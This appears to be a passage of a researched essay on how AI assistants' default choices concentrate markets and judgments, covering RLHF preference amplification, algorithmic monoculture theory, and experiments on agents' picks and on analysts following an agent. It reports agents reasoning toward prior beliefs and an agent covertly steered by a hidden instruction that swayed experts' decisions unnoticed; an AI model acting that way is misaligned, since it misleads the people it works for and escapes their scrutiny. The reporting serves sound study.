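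Changing a default may also be more complicated than editing a setting. Askell and colleagues, who wrote the constitution, report that training Claude in even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its behaviour elsewhere. For example, they say, a model taught to always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, even when this doesn't help the person, might become more concerned with covering itself than with meeting people's needs. A company that wanted fewer deposits would have to check what else the training had changed.

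### How a small majority becomes nearly everyone

Training can also exaggerate what people prefer. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of replies to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to build a *reward model*, a program that scores replies. They then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

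Say that 55% of raters prefer reply A to reply B. The standard way of fitting the scores assumes that raters choose A with probability

exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. This gives a gap between the scores of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Nothing has gone wrong so far, because anyone could work back from the gap of 0.20 to the 55%.

The exaggeration comes in the next step. Let q be the share of the time that the assistant gave A before this training, and p the share afterwards. Training looks for the p that maximises

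0.20p − β[p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The part in square brackets, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the assistant has moved from its starting point, and β sets how heavily that counts. The best p satisfies

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × exp(0.20/β).

Training multiplies the odds of A by a fixed factor. At β = 1 the factor is 1.22, which is the raters' odds of 55 to 45. At β = 0.1 it is those odds raised to the tenth power, about 7.4, and at β = 0.05 it is about 55. The table shows how often the assistant gives A after training.

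| Share of A before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 12% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 1% | 7% | 36% |

The raters' split is the same in every cell, but the assistant reproduces it only in the cell where it started out evenly split and β is 1. With a weaker penalty, the assistant almost always makes the choice that a slight majority of raters prefer.

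A lopsided starting model can also override the raters, and *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) focuses on this cause. In its formula, which corresponds to β = 1, the trained model's probability for a reply is proportional to the starting model's probability times the reward model's. If the starting model gives one reply 99% of the time, the raters' opinion hardly matters, and if it gives that reply every time, their opinion has no effect. The paper calls this extreme *preference collapse* and warns that it would make a model discard minority opinions completely. In the bottom row of the table, the assistant mostly discards the majority's opinion instead. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same mathematical family does not prevent the collapse, because the assistant is still compared with a biased starting model.

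Even if only 55% of raters choose A, the assistant can have good reason to give A every time. If A is the right dose of a medicine and 45% of the raters got it wrong, the assistant should always give A. Always giving A also pleases more people on matters of taste. If 55% of users prefer A and the assistant can't tell who they are, always giving A pleases 55% of them, while giving A 55% of the time and B the rest pleases 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45, or 50.5%.

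The same answer is therefore the best guess for each person, and the harm appears only in the total, as it did in Ithaca. Suppose A and B are two software libraries and a million people a week leave the choice to the model. A 55/45 split gives B 450,000 uses, while a 98/2 split gives it 20,000. If B's volunteers need 100,000 uses a week to keep going, B disappears under the second split. The people who preferred B can then no longer use it, and those who preferred A lose the value of having it available.

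Raters can't object to this because they judge single replies, not the distribution of replies. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI compared people's preferences with its own stated principles by asking each participant to rank four possible replies to a prompt. A participant could put the popular library first, but she could not say that she wanted assistants to recommend it most of the time and something else occasionally. Voters who had to decide on the pool, the library and the bus service separately had the same difficulty.

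The 98% figure illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for any real assistant. Real replies differ in many ways at once, and raters may not notice which library a program uses. The effect of a given β also depends on how large the scores are. Experiments that count what models pick when a choice is open are a better guide to the size of the effect.

### When a better algorithm lowers the total

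Economists and computer scientists call it *monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that decide alike. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop. Much of the current theory began with a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, which showed that firms may each have good reason to adopt a more accurate hiring algorithm, yet together hire worse people than before.

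An invented case with two firms shows how this happens. Each firm hires one person from the same hundreds of applicants, one of whom is far better than the others. A coin toss decides which firm goes first, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list. A firm's own recruiter ranks the best applicant first half the time, while an algorithm that both firms can buy does so 70% of the time. When either gets it wrong, the best applicant ends up far down the list.

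| What the firms use | Chance that either hires the best applicant | Each firm's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 75% | 37.5% each |
| One uses the algorithm, one a recruiter | 85% | 52.5% with the algorithm, 32.5% with the recruiter |
| Both use the algorithm | 70% | 35% each |

If your rival uses a recruiter, switching from a recruiter to the algorithm raises your chance of hiring the best applicant from 37.5% to 52.5%. If your rival uses the algorithm, buying it too raises your chance from 32.5% to 35%. So both firms buy it, and each ends up with a 35% chance, down from 37.5% when neither had it. The algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter, but when it misses the best applicant, the firm that hires second has no other judgment to rely on.

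Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each firm uses whatever advice suits it best, the firms' total is always at least half the best they could reach by coordinating. This holds for any number of firms and sources of advice. (The Kleinberg here is Robert, not Jon.) In the invented case the firms get 70% when 85% was possible, so they lose less than a fifth of the possible total.

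The proof compares each firm's hire with the person it would have hired under the best arrangement. If another firm has already hired that person, her value still counts towards the total. If she is still available, the firm could switch to the advice it would have used under the best arrangement and expect to do at least as well as it would have there. Since it doesn't gain by switching, it must already be doing that well. One of these two cases accounts for at least half of the best total, so the firms together always get at least half of it.

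Kleinberg and colleagues call this result reassuring, and for hiring it is, up to a point. The worst-case loss is still large, at half. The proof also requires that, for any two applicants, a source of advice is at least as likely to rank them correctly as to reverse them. A small violation of this condition weakens the limit on the loss, and a large enough one removes it. Mistakes that are random in direction satisfy the condition, but a model that systematically ranks good applicants from one kind of school below worse ones violates it, and every copy of the model shares that bias.

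### The case against worrying

Others think critics have exaggerated the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine the objections one by one. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper that started the discussion. The two reject the most common objection, that if every employer uses the same algorithm, anyone rejected by one employer will be rejected by all of them.

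They point out that the runner-up at one firm can get the job at the next, because the top applicant is no longer available. If the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without one is fixed too, whether or not firms share an algorithm. With three applicants and two firms hiring one person each, a shared algorithm can rank the applicants in six ways, and a given applicant comes last and gets no job in two of them. If the firms use separate algorithms, there are 36 pairs of rankings, and she gets no job in 12. If all rankings are equally likely, her chance of missing out is one in three either way.

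A shared algorithm might still shut out a whole group, such as people of one race. Whether this is more likely than with separate algorithms depends on how biased the algorithms are. If every available algorithm ranks all the members of some group last, sharing one guarantees that some group gets nothing, while a mixture gives someone from each group a chance. If no algorithm is that biased, sharing one guarantees that no group misses out entirely, while a mixture could exclude one by accident. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when a single algorithm's ranking determines who gets hired, whereas with many algorithms the results also depend on which firm hires first.

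The philosopher Kathleen Creel, the main critic Hedden and Raghavan answer, argues that applicants screened out by every firm's software could reasonably reject the system if a cheap alternative, such as having each firm choose partly at random, would give more people a hearing. Hedden and Raghavan reply that having a person read your application is usually worth little if you don't get the job.

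They also reject the objection that monoculture may make it harder for people to work towards a better outcome and easier for them to game the system, because they find that considerations of agency count both for and against it. They take objections about information more seriously. Many different algorithms can correct each other's mistakes, as the recruiters did in the invented case. A single algorithm may also keep choosing familiar types of applicant and never learn how others would have done. They think combining many algorithms into one could recover these benefits, but are unsure whether that would be practical.

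Their reply on exclusion is convincing for jobs, but it relies on two facts that don't hold for many of the choices AI assistants make. One is that a person can fill only one job, whereas any number of clinics can use the same software library. If an assistant ranks library A first and B second, A is still available after the first clinic uses it, so B can come second 100,000 times and never be used. A news site also remains available after an assistant cites it.

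The other is that the number of jobs stays the same. But banks can make more or fewer loans, and shops can offer a discount to anyone. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study cases like these in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. Several firms offer the same kind of opportunity, and a person needs only one of them to say yes. If the firms' models learned from the same data, someone who applies to five lenders may in effect be applying to one.

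Their main example is a small group of good applicants whom the shared data happens to leave out. If the group makes up one person in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them, and every model that learns from it may then reject them all. With 3,000 people the chance falls to 5%, and with 5,000 to under 1%. Retraining with different random settings doesn't help much if the gap is in the data, but it can help if the data is good and the mistake came from chance during training. Similarly, when a clinic owner asks a second copy of the same assistant for another opinion, the new answer may correct a random error but will probably repeat a bias the copies share.

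Sharing can also help some people at the expense of others. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2022), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, model colleges that rank students from different groups and agree more closely about some groups than others. When colleges agree more about any one group, more students in every group get their first choice. But students in that group are more likely to end up with no place, because a rejection from one college makes rejection from the next more likely, and students from other groups get the places they would have had. This happens even if every college treats each group fairly, so checking colleges one at a time would not reveal it.

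A single model can also give different answers. In the first row of the earlier table, one assistant recommends A 55% of the time and B 45%, while the assistants of ten companies that train with a weak penalty might all recommend A 98% of the time. The number of companies in a market is therefore a poor guide to how varied their assistants' choices are.

### How much agreement is too much

Testing for monoculture requires a figure for how often models would agree if they were independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the test's result depends heavily on how researchers choose that figure.

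A common way to estimate how often two independent models should agree uses only each model's accuracy. If both are right 90% of the time, they should both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for 82% agreement. But suppose both models always get 80 of 100 questions right and each has an even chance on each of the other 20. Each is still right 90% of the time, and neither affects the other, but they agree on all 80 easy questions and about half of the hard ones, or 90% overall. Compared with the accuracy-only estimate, they would appear to have eight points of excess agreement, which comes entirely from some questions being easier than others.

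Jo and colleagues found this effect in results from 72 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and from 451 models on about 12,000 harder ones. When they accounted for each question's difficulty, the apparent excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

The sceptics could still be wrong, because we can only tell which questions are hard by seeing which ones models get wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions they miss will look difficult. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement. When they added models from other companies, the OpenAI models began to look alike. Monoculture is therefore hardest to measure when it is most complete. They also proved that a flexible enough account of what independence looks like can explain away any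 pattern of agreement.

An assistant's lean is harder to measure when a question has no right answer, as when a clinic owner leaves the choice of database open. The natural comparison is then with what people would have chosen. An assistant that picks the most popular database for 90% of sites has a lean of five percentage points if owners would have picked it for 85%, and fifty points if they would have picked it for 40%. Jo and colleagues note that researchers must decide which people to compare with. Professional programmers, clinic owners who know nothing about databases, and owners who had an afternoon to read about them would probably give three different figures.

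## Experiments on models: what they pick when the choice is left open

Researchers can test whether an assistant favors some options over others by giving it the same open request hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time, and counting what it picks. They have done this most thoroughly with shopping.

### A mock shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a fake online shop with eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each kind, they gave an AI agent a screenshot of eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four and told it to buy a good product for someone with no particular requirements. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken.

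In one experiment the researchers shuffled the products' positions at random and ran each agent 1,000 times per category. The counts then work like the market shares products would have if everyone shopped through the same agent. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one fitness watch, the Fitbit Inspire, 45% of the time, while the other two agents bought it about 25% of the time. Some staplers, including the Amazon Basics one, never sold.

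No human shoppers did the same task, so 45% could be above or below the rate for people. But agents whose rates differ by twenty points can't all match the human rate.

In another experiment the researchers also varied prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges at random, in 500 versions of each page. They then fitted a formula like the one that turns raters' scores into probabilities. Product j has a score U_j, which adds up the effects of its position, price and so on, and the agent picks it with probability

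exp(U_j) / (exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)).

Based on their estimates, the table shows how often an agent would pick a product in each place if all eight were identical.

| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, fourth | 15% | 12% | 17% |
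| Bottom row, fourth | 5% | 4% | 12% |

An agent that ignored position would pick each place 12.5% of the time. All three favoured the top row, but they differed in which place in it they picked most. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. Position also affected choices when a plain ranked list replaced the screenshot.

More sensibly, the agents also bought more of a product when it was cheaper, better rated or more widely reviewed. They responded to price about as strongly as human shoppers do in other studies, and far more strongly when the instruction asked them to prioritise it, so users can reduce some of these biases by saying what they want. The shop's "Overall Pick" badge, which the researchers assigned at random, raised a product with a 10% share to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

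*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials and found that ratings, prices and persuasive nudges affected the agents' choices much more than they affect people's. With 14 of the models, a higher rating made a product 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to be chosen, although customer ratings are often a poor guide to quality.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026), an audit, found that position still mattered. Agents choosing between two products took the first one in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when little else set the products apart. When the products were identical and cost the same, every model took the first almost every time. The bias was strongest where the buyer had the least reason to care, but there the seller listed second lost nearly every sale.

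### Rewritten listings and a model update

Sellers can adapt to an agent's preferences. Allouah and colleagues picked one product at random in each category and asked GPT-4.1 to rewrite its title to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing any features. They then repeated the same 200 shuffled trials. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

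Those averages hide a lot of variation. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but the most successful made a very large one. For example, a new title that put an Aothia desk pad's size, material and non-slip surface near the front raised its share by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and a statistically insignificant 2 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only one seller in each category rewrote a title, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains would last if every seller did.

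Market shares also changed when no seller did anything. While the researchers were writing their paper, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. They reran part of the study with the same products, prices and descriptions. Being in the top row had lowered a product's odds of selection by about 7% with the preview version, but it raised them by about 80% with the official release. The Fitbit Versa watch lost 25 points of market share, and a Kenmore washing machine lost 26. Angel Soft replaced Cottonelle as the best-selling toilet paper.

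Google decided to release a new model, but it is hard to believe that anyone there decided Angel Soft should outsell Cottonelle. This is the clearest experimental example of one large decision whose effects nobody had considered, though it involves only one update. When the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 about seven weeks after the first test, they found no significant change in either.

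### Taking the first offer

A shop page shows all its products at once, but offers often arrive one at a time. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with AI agents on both sides. Some bought meals or building work for invented customers, who each wanted particular items and features such as outdoor seating. Others represented the restaurants and contractors, answered questions and sent offers.

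Buying agents running on every model that the Microsoft-led team tested strongly preferred the first offer. They accepted it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely took the third. The team estimates that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even in the least biased result, GPT-4.1 agents hiring contractors accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

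Place in the search results mattered much less. Given a list of three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each business about equally often. The difference from the mock shop may come from the shorter list or from the agents' chance to question businesses before paying.

Taking the first acceptable offer can be reasonable for one customer, who gets dinner sooner. But if every agent does it, a restaurant gains more from replying quickly than from cooking better food or charging less. The invented customers also lost out directly when the team gave their buying agents a hundred search results instead of three. Their total gains (the value of what they got, minus the price) fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The team suspects that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses, got more bad early offers, and accepted them.

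### Languages and libraries

A poor choice of software can last much longer than a poor choice of restaurant, and the person who asked for the program often can't judge the choice. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested eight models from 2023 and 2024. On 525 Python tasks that didn't name a library, each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, and all eight used the same three most often. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. That isn't always a mistake, since a reference solution is only one way to do a task.

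The evidence of a bad fit is stronger for programming languages. The researchers asked each model 100 times for initial code for each of five kinds of program, such as a fast trading platform, for which programmers usually prefer C, C++ or Rust because Python is slow. Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 model-project combinations, and no model used Rust.

When the same models were then asked to rank languages for each project, only 7 of the 40 top recommendations matched the language that the model had mostly used, and the models seldom ranked Python highly. A user who asks a model which language to use may therefore end up with a better one than a user who leaves the choice to the same model.

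Models can also favour one company. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) examined 20,026 pieces of code from seven models and found that more than 78% of the code for speech recognition used Google's services.

Newer coding agents also strongly favor particular tools. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, sent 2,430 open-ended requests, such as "add a database", to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running on three models. Their company, Amplifying, later repeated the requests with two newer models in *What Fable Actually Chooses*. One of these, Claude Fable 5, picked GitHub Actions all 55 times it chose a tool for testing and releasing code, and Stripe all 21 times it chose one for payments.

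In other categories, preferences changed from one model to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote its own code instead of using an outside tool in 11% of its picks, and Fable 5 did so in 21%. For caching, or keeping recent results so that a program needn't fetch them again, the share of self-written code rose from zero to 57%. Redis, an outside tool, was no longer the most common pick for caching, although Fable 5 added a note to every cache it wrote, naming Redis as the later replacement.

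Some of these choices fit the task well. A small program often doesn't need Redis, for example. But Fable 5 once wrote its own login system because the outside service required an account that only a person could open. Amplifying sells private benchmarks to software vendors, which gives it a reason to make agents' picks look important. Its lists of picks are still useful, especially since it used the same requests for every model.

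*What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had the same top pick in 7 of 12 categories. In six of those seven, both agents mostly wrote their own code instead of using outside tools.

These comparisons do not show how easily a user could change the models' preferences. Before collecting any data, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) registered a plan to test this in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*. They will give Claude Code and Codex five programming projects in two languages and vary the instructions, from a mild preference for existing libraries to a ban on some of them. One of their nine hypotheses concerns which libraries the agents pick when the instructions favour using a library without naming one. Others concern whether the agents tell the user which libraries they added.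 The results have not yet appeared, but registering the plan makes it harder to report only the striking ones.

### Agents in existing projects

In these tests, the narrow choices mostly appeared in new programs. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that coding agents proposed to real projects. The agents used 3,988 outside libraries, compared with 32 to 39 for each model in the earlier test.

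This is good evidence that agents don't force the same few libraries into every project. But the projects' developers had usually chosen the libraries already. Only 1.3% of the proposed changes added a new library, so much of the variety probably came from differences among the 1,832 projects. Much of the variety among newly added libraries came from a few changes that set up whole new projects. The clinic owner who asks for a booking site has no existing code for the agent to follow, so her case is closer to the tests with open requests.

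### Comparing the picks with people's

A model's tendency to pick one option matters more if it differs from what people would have done. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) gave people and six models the same small tasks. In one, they could buy a battery for $12.50 from a retailer that sells customers' data, or for $15 from one that doesn't. Seventy percent of people paid extra for privacy, and every model did so every time.

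This resembles the theoretical case in which training turns a majority preference into a nearly uniform output, though the experiment can't show that training caused it. Choosing privacy is a defensible default. But if every shopper used one of these models, the cheaper retailer would lose the 30% of customers who preferred it, and those customers would no longer get the cheaper battery.

In one task, most of the models went against the majority human view instead of exaggerating it. When asked to split ten pupils into two study groups, people mostly mixed strong and weak pupils, and the groups' average scores differed by 6.2 points. Five of the six models usually separated pupils by ability, with average differences of 17 to 28 points. A school that left this choice to one of those models could start grouping pupils by ability without having discussed it.

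*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared more than 10,000 choices of films, books and podcasts by 348 people with the choices of AI agents, including personalised ones. The agents' choices were less distinctive and less diverse than the people's.

A model that gives similar answers may still be able to produce others. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tested models in games where they did better if their answers differed. Two copies of the same model still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 9% for random pairs of models. But when instructed to list many valid answers and pick one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time, so they could have avoided much of the agreement.

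### Variety among AI analysts

Models have much more room to choose when answering open research questions than when choosing from a shop page, and the evidence that their choices vary is stronger there. In an earlier experiment, 73 teams of human researchers used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and reached widely different results. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the question to Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each.

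Codex tried about 18 statistical models per run and Claude Code about 53, compared with 16 per team in a sample of 20 human teams. Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code's were more varied. Codex still defaulted to ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs. Most estimates in all three groups could not be distinguished from zero.

Other studies also found that agents disagree. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), independent runs on the same data often reached opposite conclusions about whether it supported a hypothesis. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (November 2026) found that agents did not settle on one best method, and that most of their disagreements were over choices that also divide human researchers. Having AI reviewers pick the best papers didn't remove the differences. When the agents converged, they seemed to be copying the examples they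 had seen.

Agents that use varied methods can still lean toward one conclusion. Alizadeh and colleagues found that giving an agent an anti-immigration outlook changed its methods but not its overall estimates or verdicts. But when Claude Code was told to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates hardly changed.

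In that case a person had asked for a particular answer. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested whether agents' own prior beliefs could have a similar effect. He first measured which claims each of four agents found more likely. All four thought alcohol was more likely to cause throat cancer than a COVID-19 vaccine was. He then gave them invented health records in which an exposure raised the risk of throat cancer, and changed only the name of the exposure.

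Three of the four agents consistently found harm when the exposure was alcohol, but not when the same numbers described a vaccine. A common mistake in the vaccine runs was to adjust for follow-up visits and medicines that came after the exposure, which hid part of the harm. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred an analysis with this mistake in 66% of the vaccine runs and 6% of the alcohol runs.

A careful analyst may reasonably want stronger evidence before accepting an unlikely claim, such as that a vaccine causes throat cancer. But Yang also reversed the design, so that the exposure was harmless and the same mistake made it look harmful. Claude Opus 4.8 then avoided the mistake, but two of the other agents made it more often for alcohol than for the vaccine, which is harder to explain as ordinary caution. Someone who asked an agent what the new data showed would get an answer that partly reflected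 its prior assumptions.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the fourth agent, reached the same yes-or-no conclusion under every name in the medical task, and clearer instructions helped at least one of the others. GLM-5.2 found harm in 12% of the vaccine runs under the original instructions, and in 46% when Yang specified which effect he wanted and which measurements came after the exposure. It found harm in every alcohol run under both sets of instructions. The bias can be reduced, but a user has to know about it to write the instructions that reduce it.

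### From a lean to a market share

All of these experiments measure what a model picks. Working out what that does to a real market takes three more numbers. Let d be the share of purchases that people make through the assistant, k the share of its picks that they keep, and h the share of buyers who would have chosen the product themselves. If a is the assistant's share of picks for the product, and buyers who reject its pick go back to their own choice, the product's market share moves by

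d × k × (a − h).

Claude Sonnet 4 picked the Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time. If 25% of people would have bought it anyway, a tenth of purchases go through the assistant, and buyers keep 80% of its picks, the watch's share of purchases would rise by 0.1 × 0.8 × (45 − 25), or 1.6 percentage points. If nobody uses the assistant, or everyone overrules it, the watch gains nothing, however often the model picks it.

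Estimating the effect of the Gemini update doesn't require h, because what people would have chosen is the same before and after. On the same assumptions about d and k, the Fitbit Versa's 25-point loss in the mock shop becomes a 2-point loss in the whole market. The mock shop experiment doesn't measure d or k, and a real seller might respond by cutting the product's price or rewriting its title. The effects of several assistants that favor different products could also partly cancel out.

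## Experiments on people: do they keep what the AI chose?

The fitness watch example in the previous section assumed that k, the share of an assistant's picks that people keep, was 80%. Measuring k takes some care, because someone who ends up with the assistant's pick might have chosen it anyway.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin got round this problem in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026) by giving the agent its opinions at random. Their randomised trial, which Anthropic published, tested the common assumption that when experts work with an agent, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still decides what to measure and how to read unclear evidence. They summarise the trial for general readers in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026).

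### An agent with random opinions

The researchers asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a farm advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the members had signed up for the service, and the board wanted to know whether to roll it out to everyone or discontinue it. The board would want a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, but it had not defined productivity. Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, and then submitted an estimate and a recommendation.

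Getting to an estimate took four choices, and a competent analyst could defend either option in each.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare how farms that joined changed over time with how the others changed | Compare the two groups directly and adjust for other differences |
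| Which farms to cover | Only those that enrolled | The whole membership |
| How to weight the farms | Every farm equally | Farms that produce more count for more |

Any one of these choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). Because the threshold is 3% to 4%, an analyst could reach either recommendation without making a mistake.

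For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. A hidden instruction told the agent to argue honestly for that option, leave the data alone, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. A fifth coin flip set which way it would lean on the final recommendation. None of the analysts knew or guessed any of this, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade article.

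新智元 reports that 65% of the analysts had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, and that all had passed a test on causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies whether one thing causes another. But nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, and farming was new to them.

### How often the analysts went along

The analysts chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time. A coin flip had set that preference, so the figure would have been about 50% if the agent had had no influence.

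Herdağdelen and colleagues also report that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to pick an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. This gap is an estimate of k. Someone who would have picked yield per hectare whatever the agent favoured adds nothing to the gap, so if nobody deliberately went against the agent, the coin determined about 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analysts chose independently of the agent and agreed with it half of the time. Adding that 14% to the 72% gives 86% agreement.

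Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. This was 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed, so few were changing their minds for other reasons. The 60% probably comes from only a few dozen cases, because the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of the 200 decisions, leaving at most 46 in which the analyst took a position first.

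KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency of the first figure or proposal in a discussion to pull later ones towards it, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. The comparison fits the order of events in the trial, but an anchor can work without reasons, and this agent gave good ones.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its lean moved the recommendation by 17 points, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p ≈ 0.07). The trial also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimates. Its lean raised the rate of such recommendations by 23 points, but with so few people this could also be chance (p = 0.11).

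The agent could still affect the recommendation through the earlier steps. Knowing only how the four coins had landed, the researchers could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. But it suggests that analysts who ignored the agent's advice at the end were often following an estimate the agent had already shaped.

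### Whose reasons they gave

Afterwards the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices. Of the 50, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They still recalled most of their decisions accurately. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident as everyone else.

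Experts behaved this way before AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had an average of seven to nine years' experience, but the listed price influenced their valuations as strongly as the students'. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly denied it and cited the property's features and the neighbourhood.

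Experience did not reliably protect people in the Anthropic trial either. Nor did education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI, according to another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). But a sample of 50 is too small to rule out a modest effect of any of these.

The analysts may have had good reason to go along with the agent. Taking a well-informed colleague's advice is sensible when she gives a sound argument for one of two defensible options, and few people cite a colleague's every remark in a report. The trial doesn't show which analysts the agent persuaded and which just let it decide. In 39% of the decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks more like letting it decide. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. KIberblick quotes the researchers as saying that the agent's influence lay in "making the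 case for only one option".

An AI can also change what people do without giving any argument or advice. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), participants could take both of two boxes or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Participants were told that Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted they would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise, though no AI had actually made a prediction. The contents were already fixed when participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. Even so, 41 of 100 people took only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had filled it. In hypothetical everyday situations, predictions from a human expert had a somewhat larger effect than predictions from an AI, so the effect isn't specific to AI. The task is quite different from choosing a statistical method, but the result makes it less likely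 that good arguments fully explain the 86%.

### Fewer errors, in less time

The analysts who used the agent did better in other respects. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it.

Only 11 people worked without AI, so the 55% amounts to six of them. According to 新智元, they had chosen not to use AI, and people who decline a tool may differ in skill from those who accept it. The coin flips make the 86% a fair experimental result, but the comparison of errors was not randomized. Still, the gap between 55% and 6% is large, and the agent probably caused at least some of it.

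Each analyst therefore benefits from using the agent. She saves about 25 minutes, probably avoids a serious mistake, and gives up nothing that she can see, since a careful analyst might have picked the same option. Her employer would want her to use it too. The traveller who flew to New York on a clear June morning was in the same position.

### How far the 86% applies elsewhere

The trial can show only so much about ordinary use because it involved one task with synthetic data and a fictional board, so nobody had to live with the recommendation. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. That matters little for a gap as large as 72 points, but more for borderline results such as the 17-point result on the recommendation.

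The instruction to argue for one side is a more serious limitation. An ordinary assistant might describe both options and ask which one the analyst wants, and people would probably follow it less often. Farming experts might also have had firmer views on what counts as productivity.

But some people would probably keep more of an assistant's picks than these analysts did. The agent in the trial told the analysts that there was a choice to make. The clinic owner may hear nothing about the database or the deposit, in which case she can't overrule either. In cases like hers, k could well be above 72%, though nobody in this trial was in her position.

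### A hundred teams with the same agent

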